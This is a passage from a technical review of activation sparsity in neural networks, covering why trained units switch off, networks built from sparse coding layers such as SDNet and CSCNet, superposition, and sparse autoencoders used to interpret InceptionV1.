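where the sum runs over the other units. Before training, the outgoing weights are random, with an average of zero and no relation to each other or to the target. The second and third terms then average to zero, while the first is always positive, so gradient descent turns active units down on average. An untrained unit only adds noise to the output, and less noise means a lower loss. Li and colleagues prove the same for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The proof covers only the last hidden layer and the first training step,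 because after that the weights are no longer independent of the labels.

Most of their measurements are of transformers, the architecture behind language models. Transformers contain blocks of two fully connected layers with an activation function in between. In the language model T5, about 50 per cent of the units in these blocks were active before training and 2.7 per cent afterwards. In BERT, another language model, the average input to the activation function started at zero and soon became negative.

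The effect was weaker in convolutional networks. In ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, every layer had more than 10 per cent of its units active, and the layers near the output were the sparsest. Li and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation kept the density up, but removing it from ResNet-18 made little difference in most layers. Doubling or quadrupling the number of channels lowered the percentage of active units in nearly every layer.

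### Random labels and random images

Li and colleagues then tested whether the sparsity comes from structure in the data by training a vision transformer on altered versions of a large ImageNet dataset.

| Training data | Share of active units | Compared with normal training |
|---|---|---|
| Real images, random labels | Below 10% in all 12 layers | First five layers sparser, the rest denser |
| Random pixels instead of images | Below 10% in all 12 layers | First four layers sparser, last few denser |
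| Random pixels and labels, never repeated | Roughly 10–20% in layers five to eight | First four layers sparser, middle layers denser |

The second row is the strongest evidence against a sparse coding explanation. Images of random pixels have no sparse code over any dictionary of reasonable size, so the activations of a network trained on them aren't a sparse code of the images. Yet those activations are still far sparser than an untrained network's.

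In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues trained fully connected networks with one hidden layer on an endless supply of random images with random labels from ten classes. There was nothing to learn, and accuracy stayed at 10 per cent, the rate for guessing. The share of active units fell to nearly zero. The best a network can do on this task is ignore its input, which it does when its hidden units are inactive.

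Li and colleagues also present the sparsity of transformers as support for the view that deep networks perform sparse modelling of data. Their controls are evidence against that view, though they don't show that data and labels are irrelevant. With fully random labels, the later layers of the vision transformer became denser, so part of the normal sparsity there seems to depend on meaningful labels. Li and colleagues did not run these controls on a convolutional network. The evidence for convolutional networks comes from changing how training works.

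### Step size, weight decay and flat minima

Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022), in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, trained DenseNets, a type of convolutional network, on three sets of small images. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each update from a small random batch, and no explicit regularisation. With small steps, 50 to 60 per cent of the features in the last block were typically active, compared with 10 to 20 per cent with large steps early in training. Residual networks behaved similarly. Units whose activations have a correlation of at least 0.95 count as one, so these percentages can fall without any additional zeros and are not quite activation densities.

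Andriushchenko and colleagues start their explanation with the noise in SGD. With large steps, the weights bounce from one side of a valley in the loss to the other, and the training loss stops falling. The noise grows with the loss, so it stays strong for as long as this lasts. The noise also acts through the gradients of the network's output. The gradient with respect to a hidden unit's incoming weights is zero on every image that leaves the unit inactive. They conjecture that the noise drives these gradients down, so that each unit ends up active on as few training images as the task permits. Their theory supports this in a very simple linear model, but not in deep networks.

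The networks trained with large steps also classified better. On CIFAR-100, their test error was about 35 per cent in the basic setting, compared with 60 per cent for networks trained with small steps. It is not known whether sparser features cause the improvement.

Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training, produces a different kind of sparsity, in which some filters stay inactive for every input. *Implicit Filter Sparsification In Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes this in networks with batch normalisation and ReLU, and reports that it appears only with weight decay or the closely related L2 penalty. *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports that, in one setting with the Adam optimiser, 71 per cent of the filters were inactive on CIFAR-10 and 47 per cent on CIFAR-100.

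Dead filters lower the activation density without making any code sparser. If half of a layer's filters are dead and the other half are each active on half of all inputs, the density is 25 per cent. Deleting the dead filters raises it to 50 per cent without changing what the network computes. A density figure should therefore come with a count of dead filters. Li and colleagues checked T5 for dead units and found none.

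The most general account so far comes from Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*. A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and SGD tends to end up in such places. In a ReLU layer with input x, the gradient of the loss ℓ with respect to a unit's incoming weights is x times ∂ℓ/∂a if the unit is active, and zero otherwise. Adding up the squared gradients over all units, averaging over the data and rearranging gives

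average number of active units = G / (average of ‖x‖²(∂ℓ/∂a)² over active units),

where G is the average squared gradient. Peng and colleagues prove that, for cross-entropy, G equals a measure of flatness. When the same weights apply at many positions, as in a convolutional layer, they first give each position its own copy.

The equation holds for both dense and sparse networks, so it can't by itself explain why units switch off. The explanation depends on how the fraction's numerator and denominator change. In vision transformers, the denominator grew faster than G, especially early in training. Late in training on ImageNet, some of the sparsity disappeared.

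Peng and colleagues also replaced the activation function with one that is flat at a non-zero value over part of its range. In most of the deeper blocks, at least 70 per cent of units settled on the flat part, so they produced the same non-zero output. This counts against explanations in which training simply shrinks activations towards zero. It is less of a problem for sparse coding, because subtracting that constant from every activation gives a sparse vector, and the next layer's bias can do the subtraction. These experiments used only transformers, with an extra modification to strengthen the effect.

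### Telling a code of the input from a by-product

A sparse code of an image has to preserve the background along with the object, because rebuilding the image requires both. A classifier can discard anything that doesn't affect the label. Experiments to separate the two explanations should therefore measure what the active units preserve as well as how many there are.

The step-size experiment could do this by also measuring the error in reconstructing each layer's input from its activations and filters. Researchers would train the same convolutional network with small and with large steps, then use the same reconstruction method for both. If the error is no higher in the sparser network, training has found better atoms. If the error rises as fewer units are active, the added sparsity loses information about the input.

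Another test is to change the labels while keeping the photographs. If a layer encodes the photographs, its code should stay roughly the same whether the network learns to name objects, judge brightness or memorise random classes. The first layer's sensitivity profile barely changes with random labels, so it passes a version of this test. The later layers of the vision transformer fail, at least in that the number of active units changes with the labels.

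The random-pixel control also needs repeating on a convolutional network. If the network's late layers returned to a density of about 50 per cent, that would show that their usual sparsity depends on structure in photographs, as sparse coding predicts. If they stayed near 10 per cent, as in the vision transformer, low density would no longer count as evidence for a dictionary.

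## Networks whose layers solve a sparse coding problem by design

Some researchers design networks whose layers use their filters as a dictionary. Each layer runs a pursuit algorithm, which searches for a sparse code that reconstructs the layer's input, whereas an ordinary layer only thresholds its filter responses. Experiments with these networks show whether they can recognise images as well as ordinary networks, and how much a sparse code differs from the activations of a trained convolutional layer.

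Matthew Zeiler and three co-workers proposed an early design, the deconvolutional network, in 2010. It describes an image as a sparse code passed through several convolutions, and finding that code requires a pursuit in each layer. Zazo, Tolooshams and Ba (2019), in *Convolutional Dictionary Learning in Hierarchical Networks*, point out that the codes become less sparse as one adds layers, because each non-zero in a deep code spreads over a whole filter in the code before it.

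### Learning a dictionary of digits

Sulam and colleagues dealt with this problem by making the filters sparse too. They trained a three-layer version of the multi-layer sparse model on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, without using the labels. Their objective is the sum of the reconstruction error, a penalty on the coefficients of the deepest code, and a penalty on the number of non-zero weights in the second and third dictionaries.

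For each batch of 100 digits, the training algorithm first keeps the dictionaries fixed and finds the deepest code over the product D₁D₂D₃, with about 15 non-zero entries per digit. Then it keeps that code fixed and changes each dictionary slightly to reduce the reconstruction error. A sparsity penalty on D₂ and D₃ sets their small weights to zero. D₁ has no such penalty because the image it rebuilds doesn't need to be sparse. The algorithm never computes the two intermediate codes during training, since the sparse filters in D₂ and D₃ already limit how many non-zero entries those codes have.

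By the end, 99 per cent of the weights in D₂ and 99.8 per cent of those in D₃ were zero. This leaves about eight nonzero weights out of 800 (5 × 5 × 32) in a second-layer filter and about 13 out of 6,272 in a third-layer filter. The first-layer atoms are small edges and blobs. Each second-layer atom combines a few of them into a more complex edge. The third-layer atoms cover the whole image and look like digits or large parts of digits.

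The codes are useful for recognition. A linear classifier given the second- and third-layer codes of a similar model misclassified 1.15 per cent of new digits. A convolutional autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input) reached an error rate of 0.48 per cent, but it used pooling and about 25 times as many features.

Sulam and colleagues replaced 500 test digits with approximations that fit the learned model exactly, then added weak noise. A pursuit that started from the deepest code recovered nearly all the supports, but one that went layer by layer recovered only a small fraction, even though it was given the correct number of non-zeros. The layer-by-layer pursuit found other first-layer codes that were just as sparse and fitted the noisy image better. An ordinary convolutional network also works layer by layer, with a cruder method, so it could miss the model's codes even on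 images that have them.

Zazo and colleagues object that this model needs extremely sparse dictionaries and many channels. In their alternative, each layer splits its input into a smooth part and sparse details:

xₗ₋₁ = Aₗxₗ + Bₗuₗ.

Only the details uₗ have to be sparse. The smooth part xₗ is dense and becomes the input to the next layer, so the number of layers no longer limits sparsity. Their three-layer model classified 98.1 per cent of digits correctly with 800 filter weights. Sulam and colleagues' model reached 98.85 per cent, but it has 1.66 million weights, most of them zero. A useful hierarchy doesn't require a sparse code at every level, at least for digits.

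### SDNet

MNIST is an easy dataset, and many methods that do well on it fail on photographs. Dai, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Model for Visual Recognition*, built a network called SDNet to test sparse coding layers on harder images. They started with ResNet, a standard residual network, and replaced convolutional layers with layers whose output is defined as the solution of

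minimise ½‖x − Dγ‖² + λ‖γ‖₁.

Here x is the layer's input, D its convolutional dictionary and γ its output. All atoms have length one, and λ is 0.1 in every layer. The batch normalisation and ReLUs of the original network stay in place.

In the forward pass, the layer runs two iterations of FISTA, the accelerated version of ISTA, starting from zero. The acceleration has no effect until the third iteration, so the layer computes

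γ¹ = S(tDᵀx),
γ² = S(γ¹ + tDᵀ(x − Dγ¹)),

where S is signed soft thresholding and t is the step size. The first line is an ordinary convolution with a threshold. The second line rebuilds the input from the first code, measures what is missing and corrects the code once. An SDNet layer therefore differs from a convolutional layer mainly in making a single correction for overlapping atoms.

Training needs the derivative of the output with respect to D. Since the two iterations consist of convolutions and thresholds, standard software can differentiate through them as if they were separate layers with shared weights. After each update, the algorithm rescales every atom to length one and re-estimates the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, which determines the step size.

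SDNet's training loss depends only on the labels. Given a dictionary, the layer solves for a code that reconstructs its input, but the loss does not directly favor dictionaries that make this easy. In classical dictionary learning, by contrast, the reconstruction error influences the atoms as well as the codes.

By default, SDNet replaces only ResNet's first convolutional layer with a sparse coding layer. The version that replaces all of them is a better test of the claim that convolutional layers act as sparse dictionaries. The table gives both versions' accuracy on new images and their training speed on ImageNet.

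| | ResNet-18 | SDNet-18, first layer only | SDNet-18, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.54% | 95.20% | 95.18% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.82% | 78.31% | 78.16% |
| ImageNet | 68.98% | 69.47% | 69.37% |
| Images per second (ImageNet) | 2,100 | 1,800 | 490 |

ResNet and SDNet differ in accuracy by about half a percentage point or less, and each is sometimes the more accurate. With 34 layers, ResNet reached 72.83 per cent on ImageNet, and SDNet with all layers replaced reached 72.54 per cent. SDNet's main drawback is that it needs more computation and memory. Replacing every layer of the 18-layer network made training about four times slower and raised memory use from 24 to 122 gigabytes.

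An earlier sparse coding network, SCN, had already matched or beaten ResNet-18 on two of the three datasets. On CIFAR-100 it reached 80.07 per cent accuracy with 0.7 million weights, compared with ResNet-18's 11.2 million. But SCN codes each image patch separately, and it processed only 39 images per second in training, while SDNet-18 processed 1,500. SDNet's main advance was to make sparse coding layers fast enough for general use.

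### How sparse SDNet's codes are

Dai and colleagues measured the output of SDNet-18's sparse coding layer on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that 52 per cent of the values were zero. They call this highly sparse and contrast it with the dense output of a convolutional layer. The contrast holds only for the convolutional layer's output before its ReLU. After the ReLU, about half the outputs are zero even in an untrained network, and in VGG-16's first layer 49 per cent are nonzero.

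The density also shows that two iterations are far too few to solve the layer's optimisation problem. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and SDNet's first layer describes it with 65,536 coefficients, of which about 31,000 are non-zero. As in VGG-16's early layers, one can reduce the number of non-zeros to at most 3,072 without changing the reconstruction or increasing the sum of absolute coefficients. The problem therefore always has a solution with a density of at most 4.7 per cent, about a tenth of the density of SDNet's code.

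A full pursuit takes many more iterations. In the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), an iterative pursuit, active units suppress units with similar atoms. *WARP-LCA* (2024) ran it for 300 iterations in one comparison and 1,000 in another. More iterations hardly improved SDNet's classification accuracy, however. On ImageNet, SDNet-18 reached 69.47 per cent with two iterations, 69.51 with four and 69.79 with eight. Recognition doesn't seem to depend much on how close the code is to the true sparse code, which agrees with Denil's experiments on image patches.

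Dai and colleagues tested how well the codes preserve an image by multiplying a chosen layer's activations by that layer's dictionary, then by the previous layer's dictionary, and so on back to the pixels. For five ImageNet photographs, the first five layers gave detailed pictures, while deeper layers gave blurred outlines. An ordinary network has no comparable justification for running its filters backwards. But the procedure leaves out the normalisation and ReLUs between the dictionaries, and looking at five pictures is much weaker evidence than measuring the error. Without reconstruction errors for each layer, one can't compare SDNet's results with the poor ones that Gilbert and colleagues found for VGG-16.

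### Sparse codes compared with trained activations

Similar accuracy could mean that the two kinds of layer produce similar representations. Lundquist, Mitchell and Kenyon (2017), in *Sparse Coding on Stereo Video for Object Detection*, tested this with short videos from a pair of cameras on a car. They trained networks to find other vehicles, varying only how the first layer worked. In one network, LCA computed a sparse code over a dictionary learned without labels. In another, the first layer was an ordinary convolution whose filters were learned in the same way as the dictionary.

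The sparse code was selective for depth. A nearby object appears at different positions in the left and right images, and some atoms contain an edge with such a shift. In the sparse code, an atom with a large shift responded to nearby objects, and one with no shift responded to distant objects. None of the convolutional layers showed this selectivity. Overlap between atoms probably explains the difference. An edge at the wrong depth still matches the half of the filter that is applied to the left image, and only competition with a better-matching atom can remove that response.

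The number of zeros alone doesn't explain the difference. Lundquist and colleagues raised the threshold of the layer trained on vehicle labels until it had as many active units as the sparse code, and its units still responded at several depths. The same control failed for the convolution with sparse coding filters because the threshold removed every activation on the example image. The evidence for depth selectivity is a few example filters, so it isn't clear how general the effect is.

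They also measured detection performance as the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect and chance is 0.221. The table gives the median of six training runs.

| First layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code, filters learned without labels | 0.619 | 0.681 | 0.693 |
| Convolution, filters from sparse coding | 0.561 | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Convolution, filters trained on labels | 0.672 | 0.672 | 0.681 |
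| Convolution, random filters | 0.467 | 0.574 | 0.592 |

The first two rows are the most informative because they isolate the effect of the pursuit. Replacing the sparse code with a convolution lowered the four-layer score from 0.693 to 0.609, barely above the score for random filters. Atoms that work well for sparse coding therefore don't necessarily work well as filters applied in a single step. The sparse code's small lead over the convolution trained on labels is weaker evidence, because that convolution's scores varied by 0.086 between runs.

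*The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding* (Kim, Onweller and colleagues, 2020) compared LCA with a convolutional autoencoder on 1,000 charts and graphs. Both had 128 filters of 16 × 16 pixels. For one patch, the sparse code used five atoms, while all 128 of the autoencoder's filters gave non-zero responses. The autoencoder's filters for a red diagonal line and a blue one responded almost identically across a whole chart, but the sparse code's corresponding atoms were active only where their own pattern appeared. The average correlation between activation maps was 421 for the autoencoder and 30 for the sparse code. These values are unscaled sums, so they can exceed 1.

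Kim and colleagues conclude that sparse coding is easier to interpret, because one can attribute each part of an image to a few atoms. The comparison is weaker evidence about image classifiers, since they trained neither model on labels. Counting exact zeros also favours a method that sets coefficients to zero, and they picked the example filters by eye. Still, their results show that a longer pursuit can produce much sparser codes. About 4 per cent of their coefficients were active, or one for every nine values in the image, whereas SDNet's first layer has ten active coefficients for every value.

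### Smooth filters overlap with their own shifts

If photographs have sparse codes over convolutional dictionaries, a pursuit should remove noise from them well, because random noise has no sparse code. Simon and Elad (2019), in *Rethinking the CSC Model for Natural Images*, report that pursuit removes noise poorly. The successes of convolutional sparse coding in image processing come from tasks with little noise, in which people first remove the smooth part of the image and apply sparse coding only to the texture.

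Their explanation is that a dictionary cannot both give photographs sparse codes and have low coherence. Photographs consist mostly of smooth regions, so a code with few non-zeros needs smooth filters. But smooth filters overlap so much with their own shifts that the coherence guarantees hardly apply.

For example, with a constant filter of length 11 on a one-dimensional signal, the guarantee applies only if active atoms are at least 21 positions apart. This leaves at least ten uncovered samples between each pair, so such a code cannot describe a continuous smooth region.

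Simon and Elad's remedy is a large stride q. With q = 10, neighbouring copies of this filter share only one sample, and their inner product falls from 0.91 to 0.09. If no other pair of atoms were more similar than these, the guarantee would allow up to five non-zeros per stripe.

The position of the first atom is now arbitrary, and a single choice can leave visible blocks in the image. The method therefore codes the image once for each of the q² possible starting positions and averages the reconstructions. Averaging also has a statistical basis, because the estimate of a sparse code with the lowest expected squared error is a weighted average over all plausible supports, not the single most probable code. This estimate is usually dense, even though the code itself is sparse.

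The test used 12 standard images and a fixed dictionary of 11 × 11 cosine patterns. Scores are in decibels, and a gain of 3 decibels roughly halves the squared error. Patch averaging is the older method of coding each overlapping patch separately and averaging the results.

| Noise level | Stride 1 | Stride 10 | Patch averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 28.99 | 31.46 | 31.23 |
| 25 | 25.78 | 28.88 | 28.73 |
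| 50 | 21.49 | 25.56 | 25.32 |
| 75 | 18.83 | 23.66 | 23.28 |

Simon and Elad then turned the method into a trained network, CSCNet, with 12 iterations, 175 filters and a stride of 8. On another set of images with noise level 25, it scored 29.11 decibels. DnCNN, a leading convolutional denoiser with nearly nine times as many weights, scored 29.22. With a stride of 1, CSCNet scored 28.74, so training makes up for much of the damage that overlapping shifts cause. But CSCNet no longer has a single dictionary, because it learns separate filters for measuring the image, for the correction in each iteration and for the final reconstruction.

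The same conflict arises in recognition networks such as VGG-16, whose convolutional layers all have stride 1. Simon and Elad's results suggest that reliable codes would be hard to find with any smooth filters these layers learn, even with a full pursuit.

### Newer designs

SDNet uses the same λ in every layer, although layers may need different amounts of sparsity. *Training-Adaptive Convolutional Sparse Coding via Information Bottleneck for Robust Visual Representation* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains λ along with the filters, as *IB-AdCSCNet* (2024) had tried before. Its loss adds a small penalty on the average size of each layer's activations, so that the labels alone don't determine λ.

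With all layers of ResNet-18 replaced, their network reached 97.65 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, 80.76 on CIFAR-100 and 72.53 on ImageNet. The ImageNet result is 3.6 points above ResNet-18 and close to the 34-layer ResNet. The network trained about 14 times slower than ResNet-18. The accuracies reported for ResNet-18 and SDNet are identical to those in Dai and colleagues' paper, so they may not come from new training runs. The new network's loss also has an extra term, which makes it hard to tell how much of the gain comes from sparse coding.

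During training, λ stayed small until accuracy levelled off, then rose quickly, and it ended up larger in the later layers. Qin and colleagues interpret this as early layers keeping information and later ones discarding it. The pattern resembles the falling activation density in VGG-16, but λ doesn't measure density directly. If a layer's inputs double in size, λ has to double to produce the same zeros.

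In *A deep dictionary network-based foundation model for ultra-low-dose CT denoising*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) stack three sparse coding layers to remove noise from CT scans made with little radiation. After training on 1.1 million scans with artificial noise, the network averaged 42.99 decibels on scans of five body regions, 0.58 more than the next best method. The average was 42.49 with one dictionary layer and 42.75 with two, which supports using several layers.

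Other parts of the design matter more, however. The network generates a new dictionary for each image and computes its thresholds with a large additional module. Using fixed dictionaries instead lowered the score to 42.23, and removing the part of the threshold module that relates distant regions lowered it to 41.27. Changing the dictionary for each image is far from the classical model, in which all images share the same atoms.

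Special hardware may eventually make a longer pursuit more practical. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) runs LCA on a chip modelled on networks of neurons.

### What equal accuracy implies

SDNet loses almost no accuracy by making every layer compute a sparse code that reconstructs its input, so sparse coding layers are sufficient for recognition on these datasets. The dictionary view therefore can't be rejected on the grounds that such layers would classify badly.

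Equal accuracy doesn't show that ordinary layers compute what SDNet's layers do, because accuracy depends only on a network's final answers, and very different layers can lead to the same answers. It is especially weak evidence when SDNet has only one new layer, because Chowers and Weiss found that deep VGG networks do about as well on CIFAR-10 with a random, frozen first layer as with a trained one. Even when all its layers are new, SDNet learns its filters together with the pursuit, so its dictionaries reveal little about the filters that ResNet learns without a pursuit.

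The similarity between the two networks may also explain part of the agreement. With two iterations, an SDNet layer is a convolutional layer plus one correction, and its codes are about as dense as ordinary activations. When Lundquist and colleagues ran a much longer pursuit, the resulting code behaved differently from a convolution, and filters learned for one worked poorly in the other.

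## Whether the atoms are single channels or directions across channels

Up to this point a dictionary has mostly meant a layer's own filters, with one filter's coefficients in each channel. Researchers who study the insides of trained networks usually treat the activations as the signal instead. At each position in a layer's output, the channels form a vector a with one number per channel, and the claim is that

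a ≈ b + Dz,

where b is a fixed offset, z is a sparse code and D is a new dictionary, usually with more atoms than there are channels. An atom is now a direction across channels, for example a lot of channel 12 with a little of channel 40. It helps to have two names: a *filter dictionary* is made of the layer's own filters, and an *activation dictionary* is one that somebody fits to recorded activations.

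The multi-layer sparse model also treats activations as a signal, since it requires Γ₁ = D₂Γ₂. But its atoms must be the next layer's filters, and Γ₁ itself must be sparse. An activation dictionary doesn't have to meet either condition, so the VGG-16 measurements that count against the filter dictionary don't count against it. Having so few conditions also makes it much harder to refute.

### Two channels and three features

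Suppose a layer has two channels and photographs contain one of three features, each with its own direction of length one:

fur (0.96, 0.28), curve (0.71, 0.71), wheel (0.28, 0.96).

At strength 2, fur gives the activations (1.92, 0.56), a curve gives (1.41, 1.41), and a wheel gives (0.56, 1.92). Both channels are active on every photograph, so the activation density is 100 per cent, but only one of the three entries in the code z is non-zero. A dense layer, such as the second layer of VGG-16, where 70 per cent of the units are active, can therefore have a sparse code over an activation dictionary.

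Neither channel is enough to identify the feature by itself. If the first channel has a value of 1.41, the cause could be a curve of strength 2, fur of strength 1.5 or a wheel of strength 5. The ratio between the two channels distinguishes these cases. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, and they usually call a whole channel of a convolutional network a neuron.

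The example works because the features rarely occur together. When fur and a wheel occur together, each with strength 1, they produce (1.24, 1.24), the same as a curve of strength 1.75. The sparsest code then wrongly identifies the input as a curve.

### Superposition

A layer whose activations represent more features than it has channels holds them in superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, trace the idea to a toy model that Nelson Elhage and co-workers published in 2022. The model starts with a list of feature values f, most of them zero on any given input. It squeezes them into a shorter vector h = Wf and tries to read them back with

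f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Training adjusts W and b to make f̂ close to f. The columns of W are the feature directions. The readout is the thresholding step from the one-layer identity, with W as the dictionary. The toy model therefore tests how many atoms a network fits into a space when it can decode them only by thresholding.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Let h = f₁ − f₂, and read the features back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only one feature is present, both readings are exact. Errors occur only when both are present and partly cancel. If each feature is present independently with probability p, and its strength is then uniform between 0 and 1, the share of a feature's variance that its reading misses is

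p/(2 − 1.5p).

This is 40 per cent for p = 0.5, 5 per cent for p = 0.1 and 0.5 per cent for p = 0.01. Without the ReLU, no linear readout of h can get below 50 per cent, however rare the features are. Giving the whole dimension to one feature would also lose half the total variance. Sharing the dimension is better when p is below about 0.57, and far better when the features are rare.

With five features in two dimensions, the directions can point to the corners of a regular pentagon. A feature of strength 1 produces a reading of 1 for itself, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of −0.31 removes the neighbours' readings but also shrinks the correct one to 0.69, as soft thresholding does.

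Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a larger toy network with 30 neurons for 400 features. By the Welch bound, some pair among 400 directions in 30 dimensions has an overlap of at least 0.18, so the coherence guarantee covers at most three features at a time. The width the features need depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map that recovers every combination of k active features needs a width that grows almost as fast as k². Sparse optimisation, such as basis pursuit, needs only a width proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor.

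Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two features along the orthogonal directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) each involve both neurons, although there are no more features than dimensions. This explanation is more limited after a ReLU, because directions without negative entries are orthogonal only if they share no channel. Two such features that share a ReLU channel therefore overlap to some extent.

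### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

In the toy model the features are known. In a trained network somebody has to find them, and the usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It takes an activation vector a and computes

z = ReLU(E(a − b) + c), then â = Dz + b.

Training on millions or billions of recorded activations adjusts E, D, b and c to reduce the average of

‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

This is the sparse coding objective from before, with activations in place of image patches. The atoms have length one. Dorrell (2026) points out in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that training could otherwise lower the penalty, without changing the reconstruction, by making the atoms longer and the coefficients smaller. A common variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z.

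For a convolutional network, the SAE handles each position separately, so each atom covers a single position. The encoder is a convolutional layer with 1 × 1 filters. Like the first layer of LISTA, it performs one thresholding step with trained weights E instead of Dᵀ.

People score an SAE by the average number of non-zeros in z and the reconstruction error, which are only meaningful together. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) presents k-means clustering, principal component analysis and several other methods as versions of the same factorisation with different constraints on D and z. K-means, for instance, allows exactly one non-zero per code. At equal sparsity, SAEs had lower reconstruction errors than two older factorisation methods on four vision models, one of which, ConvNeXt, is convolutional. This doesn't show how sparse ConvNeXt's activations really are, because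 every method in the comparison produces a dictionary however sparse the activations are.

### What autoencoders found in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is a convolutional image classifier from 2014, and researchers have studied its individual neurons more closely than those of any other such network. Many of its layers split into branches with filters of different sizes and then join the branches' channels. Gorton trained SAEs on five of its early layers in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), using 5 billion activation vectors from ImageNet photographs. For the last two of these layers, Gorton used only one branch per layer.

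| Layer | Channels | Atoms per channel | Atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 2 | 128 |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 4 | 256 |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 4 | 768 |
| mixed3a, 3 × 3 branch | 128 | 8 | 1,024 |
| mixed3b, 5 × 5 branch | 96 | 8 | 768 |

The layer mixed3b contains a well-known family of curve detectors, neurons that each respond to curves of one orientation, but some orientations have no neuron. Gorton showed the network artificial curves of many orientations and radii and compared how the neurons and atoms responded. Some atoms closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to curves at the missing orientations.

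Other atoms separated features that a single neuron combines. Attempts to classify neuron 44 in conv2d1 had failed. The SAE broke it down into brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrast and complex striped patterns. Neuron 359 in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three atoms, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third atom was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with heavier sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the peak activation of the double-curve atom fell and those of the single-curve atoms rose.

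That trend is only weak evidence that the network has two separate curve features. A heavier penalty favours the dictionary that represents each curve with the fewest and smallest coefficients, and single-curve atoms do that whether or not later layers treat the two curves separately.

In a follow-up experiment, Gorton trained an SAE on all the branches of mixed3b at once. Even the most specialised atom had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight on the 5 × 5 branch, and many atoms were spread over several branches. Such an atom combines the outputs of filters of different sizes, so no single filter corresponds to it. If these atoms are the network's real features, a dictionary made up of the layer's individual filters does not contain them.

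Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, then studied five middle layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, with 16 atoms per channel and TopK set to 32. Many of the atoms relate to animals. Those in mixed4b respond to animals facing left or right, and those in later layers respond to body parts and dog breeds. Mixed4b has 512 channels and so gets 8,192 atoms, of which 32, or 0.4 per cent, are active at a time. Bozoukov chose this level of sparsity in advance, so it isn't a measurement of the layer. We would need to know how much of the activation vector those 32 atoms rebuild.

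Gorton calls the work a very early report and doesn't try to show systematically that the examples are typical. Neither study gives reconstruction errors. Both sampled mostly strong activations. Gorton made them more likely to be drawn, and Bozoukov took the ten largest vectors in each image. This saves computation, since most positions show background, but the dictionaries then describe positions where the network responds strongly rather than typical positions.

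### Different runs, different dictionaries

If the atoms belong to the network, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Fel and colleagues trained each of their SAEs four times, changing only the random seed. They matched the atoms of two runs as closely as possible and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs. For a TopK SAE on DINOv2, a vision transformer, the average was about 0.5. As a first approximation, they took this to mean that half of the concepts recurred and half were new. The same average could come from a moderate match for every atom, but that would be no better evidence that the atoms belong to the network.

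Their remedy was to build each atom as a weighted average of real activation vectors, with non-negative weights that add up to one. The resulting dictionaries were much more alike across runs. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that the comparison was unfair because the runs of the new method all started from identical dictionaries, while ordinary SAEs started from different random ones. When they gave both methods random starts, on activations from a small language model, the new method's dictionaries differed more between runs than the ordinary TopK SAE's. The average distance (one minus cosine similarity) from an atom to its nearest counterpart in the other run ended at about 0.35 for the new method and 0.17 for the TopK SAE.

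They also warn that the measure can mislead, because any two atoms near the data look similar if all the activations share a large average vector. In DINOv2, cluster centres had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.30, and subtracting the mean reduced it to zero. A convolutional layer's activations are never negative after a ReLU, so they always have such an offset, and a stability score for InceptionV1 would need the same correction. Gorton and Bozoukov did not compare runs, so it isn't known how many of their atoms would reappear in another run.

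### What a good fit leaves open

Reconstruction alone can't identify the atoms, even when true ones exist. Take a network with two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur together, and an SAE with three atoms:

(0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71), (−0.71, 0.71).

Let the encoder be ReLU(Dᵀa) with no biases. It gives the code (0.71, 0.71, 0) for (1, 0) and (0.71, 0, 0.71) for (0, 1). Both codes rebuild their signals exactly, but none of the atoms is a feature of the network. The sparsity penalty favors the true atoms here, because their coefficients would sum to 1 instead of 1.41. How much it helps in general is uncertain. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that, in a simplified version of the problem, an SAE with more atoms than there are features has many solutions with zero reconstruction loss, some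 of which recover no true feature.

Training can also stop while the loss is still far from its minimum. In an example from the same paper, an SAE with two atoms has to learn the same two features. One atom points halfway between them and fires for both, while the other never fires. Every gradient is then zero, so the atoms stop changing. An SAE can therefore be polysemantic when the network isn't. Tang and colleagues' fix ties some atoms to known directions, so it is useful only to someone who already knows a few features.

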